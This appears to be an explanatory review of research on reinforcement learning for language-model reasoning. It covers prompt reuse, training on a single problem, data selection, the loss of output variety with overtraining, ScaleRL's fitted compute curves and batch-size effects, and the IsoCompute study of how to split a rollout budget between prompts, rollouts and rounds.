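The best number of prompts is 200 with the smaller budget and 500 with twice that budget. If the same effect explains the deficit in the counting runs, training longer on the 500 mixed prompts should remove it.

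The number of passes is uncertain because Bauer and colleagues do not specify whether their batch of eight consists of prompts or answers. With eight prompts per batch, the counting runs made 24 passes over 100 prompts and 4.8 over 500. With eight answers per batch, each update used a single prompt, and the run with 500 prompts ended after 0.6 passes.

Tan and colleagues' results count against this explanation. The illustration assumes the model has to see each prompt several times to learn from it. In their experiments, a single pass over many problems worked as well as 25 passes over a few, which suggests that practice on one mathematics problem helps with others. Practice may transfer less well in the counting tasks, or the drop may be mostly noise. Tan and colleagues used a batch size of 512, so their updates were much less noisy.

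Training on few prompts also risked collapse. With 100 easy counting prompts, the validation reward peaked at 0.89 after 150 updates and fell to 0.59 by update 300, as the gradients spiked to more than 850 times their usual size. The final model did worse than the original model. Training on 100 mixed prompts for the same number of updates was stable, so repetition alone does not explain the collapse.

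### One problem, repeated

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) filled each batch with 128 copies of one problem and sampled eight answers to each copy, for 1,024 rollouts per round. Training on one geometry problem raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, led to the same score.

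An algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail worked almost as well. The problem was not hard for the model, which before training could usually do every step except the final cube root. The answer in the dataset was 12.8 instead of 12.7, but correcting it made little difference.

The run with 1,209 problems also repeated its prompts many times, reaching its best checkpoint after 1,560 rounds of 128 prompts, or about 165 passes. Wang and colleagues also trained on 7,500 problems, and that run reached its best checkpoint after about 34 passes. Average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were 35.7% for the single problem, 35.9% for 1,209 problems and 36.7% for 7,500. All three runs lasted a similar number of rounds, so the comparison agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that the amount of training matters more than the number of prompts. It also suggests that 100 passes is not a general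 limit, since the single-problem run made 256,000.

Before round 100, the model was already solving its one training problem almost every time, yet its test scores kept improving for more than a thousand rounds. When all eight answers in a group are right, each has zero advantage, so this later progress must have depended on occasional mistakes or on other terms in the training objective. One such term, an entropy bonus, rewards the model for varied output. Without it, test scores improved little after round 150. Late in training, the model's reasoning on the training problem mixed correct steps with multilingual gibberish, but its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

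The gains from training on one problem depend on the base model. Wang and colleagues trained six models on the sail problem and on larger sets. The table shows average scores on the six benchmarks, in per cent. The last column is the gain from one problem divided by the gain from 1,209.

| Model | Before | 1 problem | 4 problems | 1,209 problems | Share of gain from 1 problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
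| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 35.9 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.8 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 22.0 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 49.1 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | – | 38.2 | 58% |

Training on one problem nearly matches training on the full set only for the two mathematics models without instruction tuning. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, it falls 7 points short. The share of the full-set gain that one problem achieves is imprecise for Llama and the instruction-tuned Qwen model, because even the full set improved these models by less than 3 points.

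Wang and colleagues also attribute a large part of the improvement to the model learning the expected answer format rather than mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B sometimes repeats a stray word and never gives a final answer. Training it for 20 steps with only the entropy bonus and no reward for right answers raised its MATH500 score from 36.0% to 63.4%. Training it on the sail problem, with an absurd answer marked as correct that the model never guessed, led to 64.4%. They found that learning the format also explained a large part of the gain from training on the full set.

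A model's starting score can depend considerably on how strictly the grader treats format. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accepted a response if any boxed expression in it was right. Under this rule, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.5% on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning, compared with 51.0% in Wang and colleagues' tests, although the two teams also sampled answers differently. Chen, Zheng and colleagues suggest that format explains part of the success of tiny training sets.

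The one-problem result is therefore good evidence that a model with strong mathematical skills needs very little data to start using them reliably, but much weaker evidence that one problem can teach new mathematics. Some problems did add to the gain from format. The sail problem, for example, took the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model to about 74%, some 10 points above training without a reward. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the approach to other subjects, reporting that one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects did better still.

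### Selecting which problems to keep

Selecting problems can make a small set look better than its size suggests. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO on 8,523 problems and recorded how each problem's reward changed between passes. They then kept the 1,389 problems whose reward curves were closest to the average curve. The table gives the average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

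| Training set | Problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 40.5% |
| Full set | 8,523 | 57.0% |
| Random subset | 1,389 | 49.4% |
| Selected subset | 1,389 | 58.1% |

The selected subset did slightly better than the full set, while a random subset of the same size did much worse. But selecting it required a training run over all 8,523 problems, so the method saves neither the work of collecting them nor the compute of that first run. It could still be worthwhile if developers reuse the subset for later runs. Wang and colleagues also relied on an earlier run, ranking all 1,209 of their problems by how much the model's accuracy on each varied over 500 steps. Their method depended less on the ranking, however, since most of the problems they tried one at a time raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more.

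The poor result for the random subset seems to conflict with both the reuse experiment and one of Wang and colleagues' runs. In that run, 16 random problems brought the same base model to 76.0% on MATH500, while in *LIMR*, 1,389 random problems brought it to only 66.0%. A shortage of problems can't explain that difference. One possible cause is the length of training, since *LIMR* doesn't specify whether its runs made equal numbers of updates. If they made equal numbers of passes through their data instead, the random subset got about a sixth as much training as the full set. The selected subset would also have had less training, which would make the selection more impressive. Wang and colleagues also used the test benchmarks to choose which checkpoint to report, which favours their result.

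### Twenty passes and the loss of variety

A model trained repeatedly on the same problems can keep improving on them after its accuracy on other problems has levelled off. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the roughly 7,500 training problems in MATH, with eight rollouts per problem. Training success and validation accuracy rose together for the first five passes. After that, training success climbed from 68.69% to 77.06%, while validation accuracy stayed at around 72%. The share of eight-rollout groups with at least seven correct answers rose from 16.0% to 64.3% over the run, so most of the later training went to problems that the model already solved in nearly every attempt.

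Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found a similar gap on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They compared ordinary GRPO with a version that, every ten steps, discarded all but the largest component of the change to each weight matrix. On both a Qwen and a Llama model, ordinary GRPO reached much higher training rewards but only marginally better test accuracy.

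Chen and colleagues also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A high pass@256 means the model can answer most problems correctly at least once in 256 tries. The table shows averages over two of the harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath.

| Stage | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
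| Before training | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 passes | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 passes | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The first five passes raised pass@1 by 11 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.5. The next fifteen raised pass@1 by only 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 by another 4.6. So the model was losing variety from the start, but pass@1 improved much more early on.

Training reinforces the right answers that the model happens to sample, which are mostly the ones it already favours. This concentrates probability on a few solutions and makes the others less likely. Training on a problem that the model already solves once in eight tries also adds almost nothing to pass@256, because 256 attempts are practically certain to include a right answer. The problems that could raise pass@256 are those with no right answer in the sampled group.

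Chen and colleagues tested this by updating the model only on problems it failed in all eight rollouts. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on the harder benchmarks. With standard GRPO, the model learns nothing from such groups, but their version gives each wrong answer a reward of −1 without comparing it with the rest of the group, so the update makes the sampled mistakes less likely.

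Stopping early is simpler, but it may reduce accuracy somewhat. In a training variant that gives less weight to correct answers, stopping after five passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 73.7% to 77.4% but lowered pass@1 from 38.5% to 36.3%.

Repetition may not cause the loss of variety. Chen and colleagues did not train on fresh problems for the same number of updates, and doing so might have reduced variety just as much. Tan and colleagues' reuse experiment doesn't settle the question because they measured the error rate, not how many different solutions a model can find.

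### Number, difficulty and type of prompts

Researchers call a prompt set diverse if it has many prompts, if the prompts vary in difficulty, or if they cover several types of task. These properties may have different effects. Tan and colleagues' reuse experiment and the comparison of 500 with 6,000 prompts in *IsoCompute Playbook* are both about the number of prompts.

Bauer and colleagues' advice to prefer diverse data is mostly about mixing difficulty levels. On counting problems, 100 mixed prompts matched 500 easy ones, which they describe as a fivefold gain in sample efficiency. On graph problems, the easy sets did better at every set size. The mixed sets contained larger graphs, and the model more often reached its 2,048-token limit before finishing an answer. In the mixed runs, 67–73% of responses contained no answer the grading program could read, compared with 59–65% in the easy runs.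 Hard prompts are of little use if the model can't finish answering them. Bauer and colleagues caution that their easy and mixed sets differ in several ways at once, including the types of operation and the number of steps.

*LIMR* suggests that a wide range of difficulty is not always an advantage. Its selection rule tends to drop problems that the model always or never solves, which narrows the range, and the smaller set did at least as well. In *Forge*, the mix of difficulties hardly mattered for the travelling-salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route. With the puzzles in order of difficulty, solutions scored an average of 29.0% against a reference algorithm after training on mostly easy puzzles, 27.1% after an even mix and 28.2% after mostly hard ones. A problem's difficulty also depends on the model and changes as the model learns, so a good mix for one model may not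 suit another.

*Forge* also varied the number of task types, training models on three, five, seven or all ten of its kinds of optimisation puzzle. It tested them on five unrelated benchmarks covering logic, mathematics, scientific knowledge and following instructions. The average score rose from 50.4% before training to 53.0% with three types, 52.9% with five, 53.1% with seven and 53.6% with ten. *Forge* concludes that the variety of tasks drives generalisation more than the quantity of data does. The results support this only weakly, since going from three types to ten added 0.6 points and a model trained on the travelling-salesman problem alone reached 52.9%.

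Tan and colleagues found less transfer from training on mathematics alone. Scores on code and science questions barely changed, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, training on the single geometry problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on an easy set of science questions from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. Both training sets contained only mathematics, so the number of task types can't explain the difference.

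## ScaleRL: a curve fitted to a 100,000 GPU-hour run

Most of the language-model runs described so far ended within about two thousand updates, which leaves open whether their results hold for much longer training. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing how well the early part of an RL run predicts the rest, and their longest run took 100,000. They varied the batch size, group size, answer length and many details of the algorithm, but not the number of prompts.

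### The model, the prompts and the recipe

Most experiments use an 8-billion-parameter model, which Khatri and colleagues first fine-tuned on worked solutions. During RL, the model can write about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and then a solution of about 2,000 tokens. The reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

The prompts come from Polaris-53K, an open collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 of them at random and trained on the rest. Every 100 updates, the model answered each held-out problem 16 times, and the share of right answers is the score that the curves describe. With 16,000 answers per evaluation, the random error from sampling is at most 0.004. But the held-out problems come from the same collection as the training problems, so the score measures progress on familiar kinds of problem.

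Khatri and colleagues started from a version of GRPO and tested changes to it one at a time, in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices, all of them existing methods, in a recipe called ScaleRL. PipelineRL keeps the GPUs busy by having 64 of the 80 generate answers continuously while the other 16 update the weights. The generating GPUs switch to the new weights even in the middle of an answer. A loss function called CISPO limits how much each token counts in the update when the model has changed since generating it. ScaleRL also drops uniform groups without replacing them, and it permanently stops using a prompt once the model solves it at least 90% of the time.

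The recipe also uses higher numerical precision in the model's last layer. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the update is sensitive to this mismatch. Making this change to the starting recipe raised its estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

Khatri and colleagues then removed the parts of ScaleRL one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The estimated ceilings stayed within about 0.02 of one another, and the runs differed mainly in speed. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other parts were in place. The effect of a design choice on the ceiling therefore depends on the rest of the recipe, and the same may be true of batch size.

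### A curve with a ceiling

The formula for the score after C GPU-hours is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start and A is the asymptote, so A − R₀ is the most that training can add. The fraction 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B) is the share of this gain achieved so far, which is one half at C = C_mid. B sets how quickly the run achieves the rest. With B = 1.92, the value for the standard ScaleRL run, reaching 90% of the gain takes 3.1 times as much compute as reaching half of it, compared with nine times for B = 1.

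A run with a low C_mid and a high B can look good early but still end up below a slower run with a higher A. Khatri and colleagues therefore advise developers to look for a higher A first and improve speed afterwards. Because C counts GPU-hours, software that wastes less time also improves B or C_mid, even if the model learns no more from each rollout.

Fitting A, B and C_mid all at once was difficult, so Khatri and colleagues used a grid search. They tried every value of A from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005 with each of 100 evenly spaced values of C_mid between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours, for a total of 7,100 combinations. For each combination they found the best B, and they kept the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

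The fits leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which in most runs is roughly the first pass through the prompts, or about 1,000 updates. The score rises quickly and almost in a straight line during this period, whereas an S-shaped curve starts slowly. The less stable recipes also tended to stall or fluctuate early on. A later cut-off would have left fewer evaluations to fit, and an earlier one often added noise. Khatri and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic, and it makes little difference for their stable runs.

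### From 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours

In the main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with a batch size of 2,048, then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 updates. The later scores followed the curve closely. The team also tested Llama-4 Scout, a larger model that uses only part of its weights for each token. Its scores followed a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours until the run reached 45,000. Three runs of the standard recipe, with a batch size of 768, also followed their curves when extended from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours.

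These extensions are long in GPU-hours, but little of the fitted gain remained when they began. The table shows the share of its total gain that each run had achieved, calculated from the published values of B and C_mid. These shares do not depend on R₀ or A.

| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Extended to | Share of gain at end of fit | Share of gain at end of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, batch 768 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |
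| 8 billion parameters, batch 2,048 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |

If R₀ was 0.3, the curve for the longest run predicts a rise from 0.621 to 0.637 over its last 50,000 GPU-hours. A guess that the score would stop rising at 50,000 GPU-hours would have been off by less than two percentage points. The test is still informative, because the run could have collapsed or kept climbing at its earlier pace, and it did neither. But it doesn't show that the first few thousand GPU-hours are enough to find the ceiling.

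Many of the comparisons between recipes relied on ceilings estimated from short runs. By 4,000 GPU-hours, the standard ScaleRL run had achieved about 70% of its gain, and a fit to the data from 1,500 hours up to that point uses fewer than 20 evaluations. In slides for ICLR 2026, Khatri and colleagues warn that longer training cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling. That is true by definition if the ceiling is known, but an estimate from a short run may be wrong.

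The formula also cannot represent a collapse in training. The GRPO recipe in the study became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as a growing share of answers hit the length limit. At a batch size of 768, training usually broke down once that share reached 10–15%. Khatri and colleagues recommend monitoring it as a warning sign.

According to Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), the ScaleRL fits are mostly useful for deciding which algorithm to run for much longer, whereas pre-training scaling laws help developers choose the configuration of a large run that they can't test beforehand.

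### Why a power law does worse

The usual power law from pre-training, adapted to a score that rises towards a ceiling, would be

R(C) = A − D / C^B

where D is a constant. When C is much larger than C_mid, the sigmoid turns into this formula. The term (C_mid / C)^B is then small, and 1 / (1 + x) is close to 1 − x for small x, so

R(C) ≈ A − (A − R₀) × C_mid^B / C^B

This is a power law with D = (A − R₀) × C_mid^B. The two formulas therefore match at the end of a run but differ at the beginning and middle, which are the parts available for a forecast. The table shows the ceilings that Khatri and colleagues obtained for the 100,000-hour run from different stretches of data.

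| Data used (GPU-hours) | A from power law | A from sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500–50,000 | 1.0 | 0.645 |
| 5,000–50,000 | 0.74 | 0.645 |
| 0–50,000 | – | 0.645 |
| 0–100,000 | – | 0.655 |

The scores levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the data from 1,500 GPU-hours onwards predicts that the model will eventually solve every problem. It gives the right ceiling only when fitted to late data, such as from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, and by then the run has already used most of the compute that a forecast might save.

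The shapes of the curves suggest why. A power law of this kind rises fastest at the start and then slows, whereas the sigmoid for this run speeds up until about 4,900 GPU-hours before slowing. A power law can fit a slow start only by flattening very gradually, which implies a high ceiling. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours removes the accelerating part and lowers the estimated ceiling from 1.0 to 0.74.

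The grid search stops at A = 0.800, so the sigmoid fit could not have returned 1.0. This probably didn't affect the comparison, since 0.645 is well inside the grid. Fitting a sigmoid also requires a run long enough for the curve to flatten, and most of the runs in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) ended before that point. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives an alternative approximation that is linear in the logarithm of compute.

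### When the larger batch overtakes the smaller one

Khatri and colleagues published fitted values for three batch sizes. The last four columns of the table are scores calculated from those values, assuming R₀ = 0.3.

| Batch size | A | B | C_mid | 10,000 hours | 20,000 hours | 50,000 hours | 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 | 0.576 | 0.596 | 0.603 | 0.604 |
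| 768 | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | 0.589 | 0.604 | 0.609 | 0.610 |
| 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | 0.460 | 0.554 | 0.621 | 0.637 |

The run with a batch of 2,048 took more than four times as long as the run with 768 to reach half of its gain, but its ceiling is higher. The curves cross where

(0.610 − R₀) / (1 + (2,542 / C)^1.92) = (0.645 − R₀) / (1 + (10,909 / C)^1.70)

With R₀ = 0.3, this happens at about 38,000 GPU-hours. A developer comparing the two at 16,000 GPU-hours would have found the larger batch seven points behind.

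The value of 0.3 is an assumption. Khatri and colleagues do not state R₀, and it is not one of the three parameters they fit, so they presumably fixed it at a measured score. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which borrows the formula, uses the first score it observed. The answer depends on it quite strongly:

| Assumed R₀ | Curves cross at (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51,000 |
| 0.2 | 45,000 |
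| 0.3 | 38,000 |
| 0.4 | 30,000 |
| 0.5 | 21,000 |

The curves cross earlier when the starting score is higher, because there is less to gain. The larger batch's extra 0.035 in final score is then a larger share of the gain, so it can match the smaller batch while further from its own ceiling.

Errors in A also move the crossing. With R₀ = 0.3 and the other parameters fixed, lowering the larger batch's A by 0.02 delays the crossing to about 63,000 GPU-hours, while raising it by 0.02 brings the crossing forward to about 29,000. A refit would also change B and C_mid, so these figures are only a rough guide. The published numbers are precise enough to place the crossing only somewhere in the tens of thousands of GPU-hours.

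Khatri and colleagues describe a general pattern in which smaller batches look better early and larger ones overtake them. Their fitted curves show this only for the batch size of 2,048. The curve for 512 is below the curve for 768 throughout the fitting range, whatever the value of R₀, so the smaller of those two batches has no early advantage. The evidence that larger batches reach a higher ceiling comes from one large-batch run.

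### Is the higher ceiling real?

Khatri and colleagues repeated the standard run three times to estimate the error in A, the fitted ceiling. The values varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, and the researchers took 0.02 as a reasonable margin of error. The difference of 0.005 between batches of 512 and 768 is well within that margin, but the difference of 0.035 between 768 and 2,048 exceeds it.

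Three runs are too few to estimate a margin precisely. If the three ceilings were 0.595, 0.610 and 0.625, for example, their standard deviation would be 0.015, and the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.021. A gap of 0.035 would then be 1.7 standard deviations, which could occasionally happen by chance. The repeats also all used a batch of 768 and 16,000 GPU-hours, so they don't directly measure the variation between longer runs with a larger batch.

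Other runs in the study make chance a less likely explanation. Three runs in which Khatri and colleagues divided the standard batch differently between prompts and rollouts had ceilings between 0.585 and 0.595. None of the runs with small batches and answers of the standard length comes close to 0.645. The large-batch run needed little extrapolation because its scores levelled off near 0.65. The smaller batch's ceiling is less certain because the three repeats stopped at 16,000 GPU-hours, less than half the time to the estimated crossing. If their scores had kept rising slowly after that point, the crossing would come later or not happen at all.

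The learning rate is a bigger problem for the interpretation. Khatri and colleagues report a constant rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ after a 100-update warm-up and don't mention changing it for other batch sizes. If they kept the same rate, it may have been too low for the larger batch and caused part of its slow start. Li and colleagues found that a larger batch learns more slowly per sample when the rate is unchanged. With a retuned rate, the larger batch might overtake the smaller one well before 38,000 GPU-hours.

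The unchanged learning rate could also have helped the larger batch at the end of training. Gradient noise keeps pushing the weights away from the best values that training could reach, and a lower learning rate reduces this effect, much as a larger batch does. A batch of 768 with a lower rate might therefore have reached a higher ceiling too. The study did not include such a run, so the result is safest to read as a comparison of two combinations of batch size and learning rate, one of which had less noise.

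A larger batch may also help with ScaleRL in particular, because its filtering shrinks the working batch as uniform groups become more common, and a larger batch leaves more groups after filtering. Khatri and colleagues make a similar point about answers that hit the length limit, which occasionally reached about 7% in the large-batch run. They say training stayed stable because enough other answers remained.

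Allowing longer answers raised the ceiling by the same amount as the larger batch. With a batch of 768 and a limit of about 32,000 tokens, A was again 0.645 and C_mid was 11,272 GPU-hours, so this run improved just as slowly at first. The larger Scout model raised the ceiling further, with an A of 0.710 and a C_mid of only 4,242 GPU-hours. Scout passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of its RL compute, though this excludes the extra compute needed to pre-train a larger model.

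### Prompts or rollouts?

The batch size of 2,048 in the largest run is very probably a count of rollouts, from 128 prompts with 16 rollouts each, although Khatri and colleagues write of a "batch size of 2048 prompts". Elsewhere they count batches in rollouts, as with the standard 768 and with a batch of 1,280 in another experiment, which is 80 prompts with 16 rollouts each. They also list 512, 768 and 2,048 together as values of one quantity, and describe their larger batches as 2.5 times larger. Going from 768 to 2,048 rollouts is an increase of 2.7 times, while a batch of 2,048 prompts would have 32,768 rollouts, an increase of 43 times.

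The longest run used 100,000 / 7,400 = 13.5 GPU-hours per update, about nine times the roughly 1.5 used in the early part of most other runs. That increase is too large for 2.7 times as many rollouts and too small for 43 times as many. Answers became longer during the large-batch run, which accounts for some of the difference, and the number of GPUs may also have changed.

The split between prompts and rollouts seems to matter much less than the total batch size. Khatri and colleagues varied the group size, the number of rollouts per prompt, while keeping the total fixed. The prompt counts in the table are based on the assumption that this total was the standard 768 rollouts.

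| Rollouts per prompt (G) | Prompts (P) | A | B | C_mid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96 | 0.585 | 2.44 | 2,542 |
| 16 | 48 | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 24 | 32 | 0.590 | 2.22 | 3,054 |
| 32 | 24 | 0.595 | 2.07 | 2,936 |

Khatri and colleagues describe the curves as essentially unchanged. The highest and lowest ceilings differ by 0.025, slightly more than their margin of error, but the ceiling shows no trend as the group grows, rising, falling and then rising again. The best result came from 16 rollouts, the setting they had used while choosing the rest of the recipe. They leave open whether how the batch is divided between prompts and rollouts matters more at batch sizes of 2,000 and above.

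This comparison also changed how often the model saw each prompt. For the same total number of rollouts, a run with 8 per prompt makes four times as many passes through the prompt set as a run with 32. The similar curves suggest that, over this range, neither group size nor repetition has much effect on performance on held-out problems, unless the two effects cancelled out.

### Stagnation on outside benchmarks

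Batch size made a clearer difference on tests from outside the training collection, such as the AIME 2024 competition problems. In runs with smaller batches, scores on these tests stopped improving early, even while the held-out score kept rising. Khatri and colleagues did not see this stagnation with larger batches.

So the fitted curve can keep rising after the model has stopped improving on problems unlike those it trained on. Khatri and colleagues say that their main aim is to predict the held-out score, and that a full account of generalisation is beyond the study. They observe that the held-out score and scores on other kinds of problems generally rise together, but the exceptions matter when choosing a batch size. A developer who stopped before the crossing point would prefer the smaller batch because of its held-out score and might still get the worse model.

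At a given number of rollouts, runs with different prompt batch sizes have made the same number of passes over the training prompts, so more repetition does not explain the stagnation. However, the smaller-batch run has made more updates, each based on less data. The model may learn more habits from these noisier updates that help only on the training prompts, but the study does not test this.

To see whether the larger batch preserved more variety in the model's output, Khatri and colleagues measured entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. Entropy fell almost identically, update by update, in the runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048, although the larger-batch run did much better on outside benchmarks. They conclude that entropy is not a reliable predictor of performance.

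However, when the runs are compared at equal numbers of rollouts instead of updates, the larger-batch run has lost less entropy because it has made fewer updates. It also did better on outside tests. This doesn't prove that higher entropy caused the better results, but it weakens the case for ruling it out.

### One prompt set throughout

With 128 prompts per round, the longest run used 7,400 × 128 = 947,200 prompts, counting repeats. That is an average of 18 passes over about 52,000 different prompts. (If the batch had really contained 2,048 prompts, the average would be 291.) The number of passes varied widely between prompts because ScaleRL retires those the model has mastered. Easy problems left the set after a few passes, and the hard ones that remained came up more than 18 times.

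One pass of the longest run took about 5,500 GPU-hours at its average speed, so leaving the first 1,500 hours out of the fit removed only about a quarter of the first pass, whereas it removed the whole first pass in the smaller-batch runs. Keeping the rest seems harmless, since the fit that starts at 5,000 hours gives the same ceiling.

Eighteen passes is within the range that Tan and colleagues found harmless on mathematics problems. It is also close to the 20 passes that Chen, Zheng and colleagues made through a set of 7,500 problems, where accuracy on new problems stopped improving after about five passes. In the longest ScaleRL run, the held-out score was still rising slowly after nine passes. ScaleRL's larger prompt set may have helped, but the two studies also differ in model, algorithm and batch size.

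Khatri and colleagues never varied the size of the prompt set on its own, so they can't separate these explanations. All the mathematics runs used the same set of problems. One run added programming problems, which changed the type of problem as well as the number. Its curves for mathematics and code were both predictable, with ceilings of 0.595 and 0.615. They state their formula for a "fixed model and training data" and list the role of training data among the questions for future work.

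A is therefore the ceiling for this one collection of problems. Interconnects also criticizes the lack of a dataset comparison and calls for someone to repeat the experiments with different data. It adds that 8-billion-parameter models can already solve most problems of this kind after ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions, so a shortage of hard problems may limit longer runs or stronger models before compute does.

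## IsoCompute: dividing a sampling budget between prompts, rollouts and rounds

Khatri and colleagues saw little difference when they divided a batch of 768 rollouts in different ways, but they tried only groups of 8 to 32 rollouts per prompt. *IsoCompute Playbook*, which Cheng and colleagues released in March 2026 and presented at ICML that year, covers a much wider range. Cheng and colleagues fix the total number of rollouts, N = P × G × M, and look for the split between prompts per round (P), rollouts per prompt (G) and rounds (M) that gives the best score. Their main finding is that the best group size, G, grows with the budget, up to a limit that depends on the model and the prompts.

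### The grid of runs

The study used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Most runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, and some used Qwen3-4B-Instruct or Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, the model attempted each problem 16 times, and Cheng and colleagues built two prompt sets from the results. The easy set has 6,000 problems that the model solved in 30–60% of its attempts. The hard set has 5,000 problems that it solved at most once. Each set comes with 300 held-out problems of similar difficulty, and the score is the average accuracy over four answers to each held-out problem.

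P ranged from 32 to 1,024 and G from 8 to 2,048, both in doublings, with one model update per batch. Hardware limited the rollout batch, P × G, to 65,536 on easy prompts and 16,384 on hard ones, so with 1,024 prompts per round, G could not exceed 64 on the easy set or 16 on the hard set. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this limit is why the best G seemed to level off early in runs with large P.

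### Regularisation and learning rate

Collapsed runs would make the comparison of splits meaningless, so the team first looked for settings that kept training stable. On easy prompts, the model tended to put nearly all its probability on a single token at each step and stop exploring. An entropy bonus prevented this, and a KL penalty kept the bonus from pushing the model too far.

On hard prompts, the same bonus could make entropy and answer length grow out of control. Most groups for these prompts contain no right answer and contribute nothing to the policy gradient, so little counteracts the bonus. Switching off both terms for groups whose answers all scored the same helped, but training was most stable without either term. The runs on easy prompts therefore used both terms, while those on hard prompts used neither. That difference could have affected the comparison, although Cheng and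 colleagues found the same trends on easy prompts without the two terms.

For the learning rate, they started from a value that worked well with 1,024 rollouts per round, then raised G from 8 to 64, which made the batch eight times as large. Keeping the old rate slowed learning, and multiplying it by eight made training unstable. Multiplying it by √8, about 2.8, worked best, so they used this rule throughout:

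learning rate = 10⁻⁶ × √(P × G / 1,024)

The rule gives 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the smallest batch in the grid, 256 rollouts, and 8 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest. Both batch sizes are well outside the range in which the team tested it. The rule also depends only on the product of P and G, which may be too simple. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, tuned the rate separately for each split of 64 rollouts. The best rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵ for 16 prompts with 4 rollouts each, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for 8 with 8, and 10⁻⁵ for 4 with 16. These rates follow no clear order, which suggests that some of the variation is noise, since each setting had only two short runs. But in one of Koyluoglu's configurations, doubling the best rate lowered the score by four percentage points, which is as large as many of the differences between splits.

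### Larger budgets favour larger groups

Cheng and colleagues fixed P at 32, plotted the score against total rollouts for each group size, fitted an S-shaped curve to each plot, and recorded which group size was ahead at each budget. Small groups improved quickly and then levelled off, while larger groups started slowly but improved for longer and eventually overtook them. On easy prompts, the best group size rose with the budget to about 512, and larger groups, up to 2,048, never did better. On hard prompts, the best group size levelled off at about 128, and groups of 512 ended with a lower score.

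Small groups almost inevitably lead early because they update more often. With 32 prompts, one round takes 256 rollouts at G = 8 and 65,536 at G = 2,048, so the G = 8 run makes 256 updates with the rollouts that the G = 2,048 run needs for one. The learning-rate rule makes the G = 2,048 run's update 16 times as large, which only partly compensates. The later part of the curves is more informative, because the small-group runs stop improving even though they still update frequently.

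The study also measured how much the score varied when only G or only P changed:

| Prompt set | Varying G, with P = 32 | Varying P, with G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| Hard | 3.1% | 2.2% |

(The team's blog version gives 3.8% instead of 3.1%.)

The easy-set result suggests that larger groups do more than reduce gradient noise by enlarging the batch. Raising P from 32 to 1,024 also made the batch 32 times as large but hardly changed the score. G may appear to matter more than P partly because it could vary over eight doublings and P over only five.

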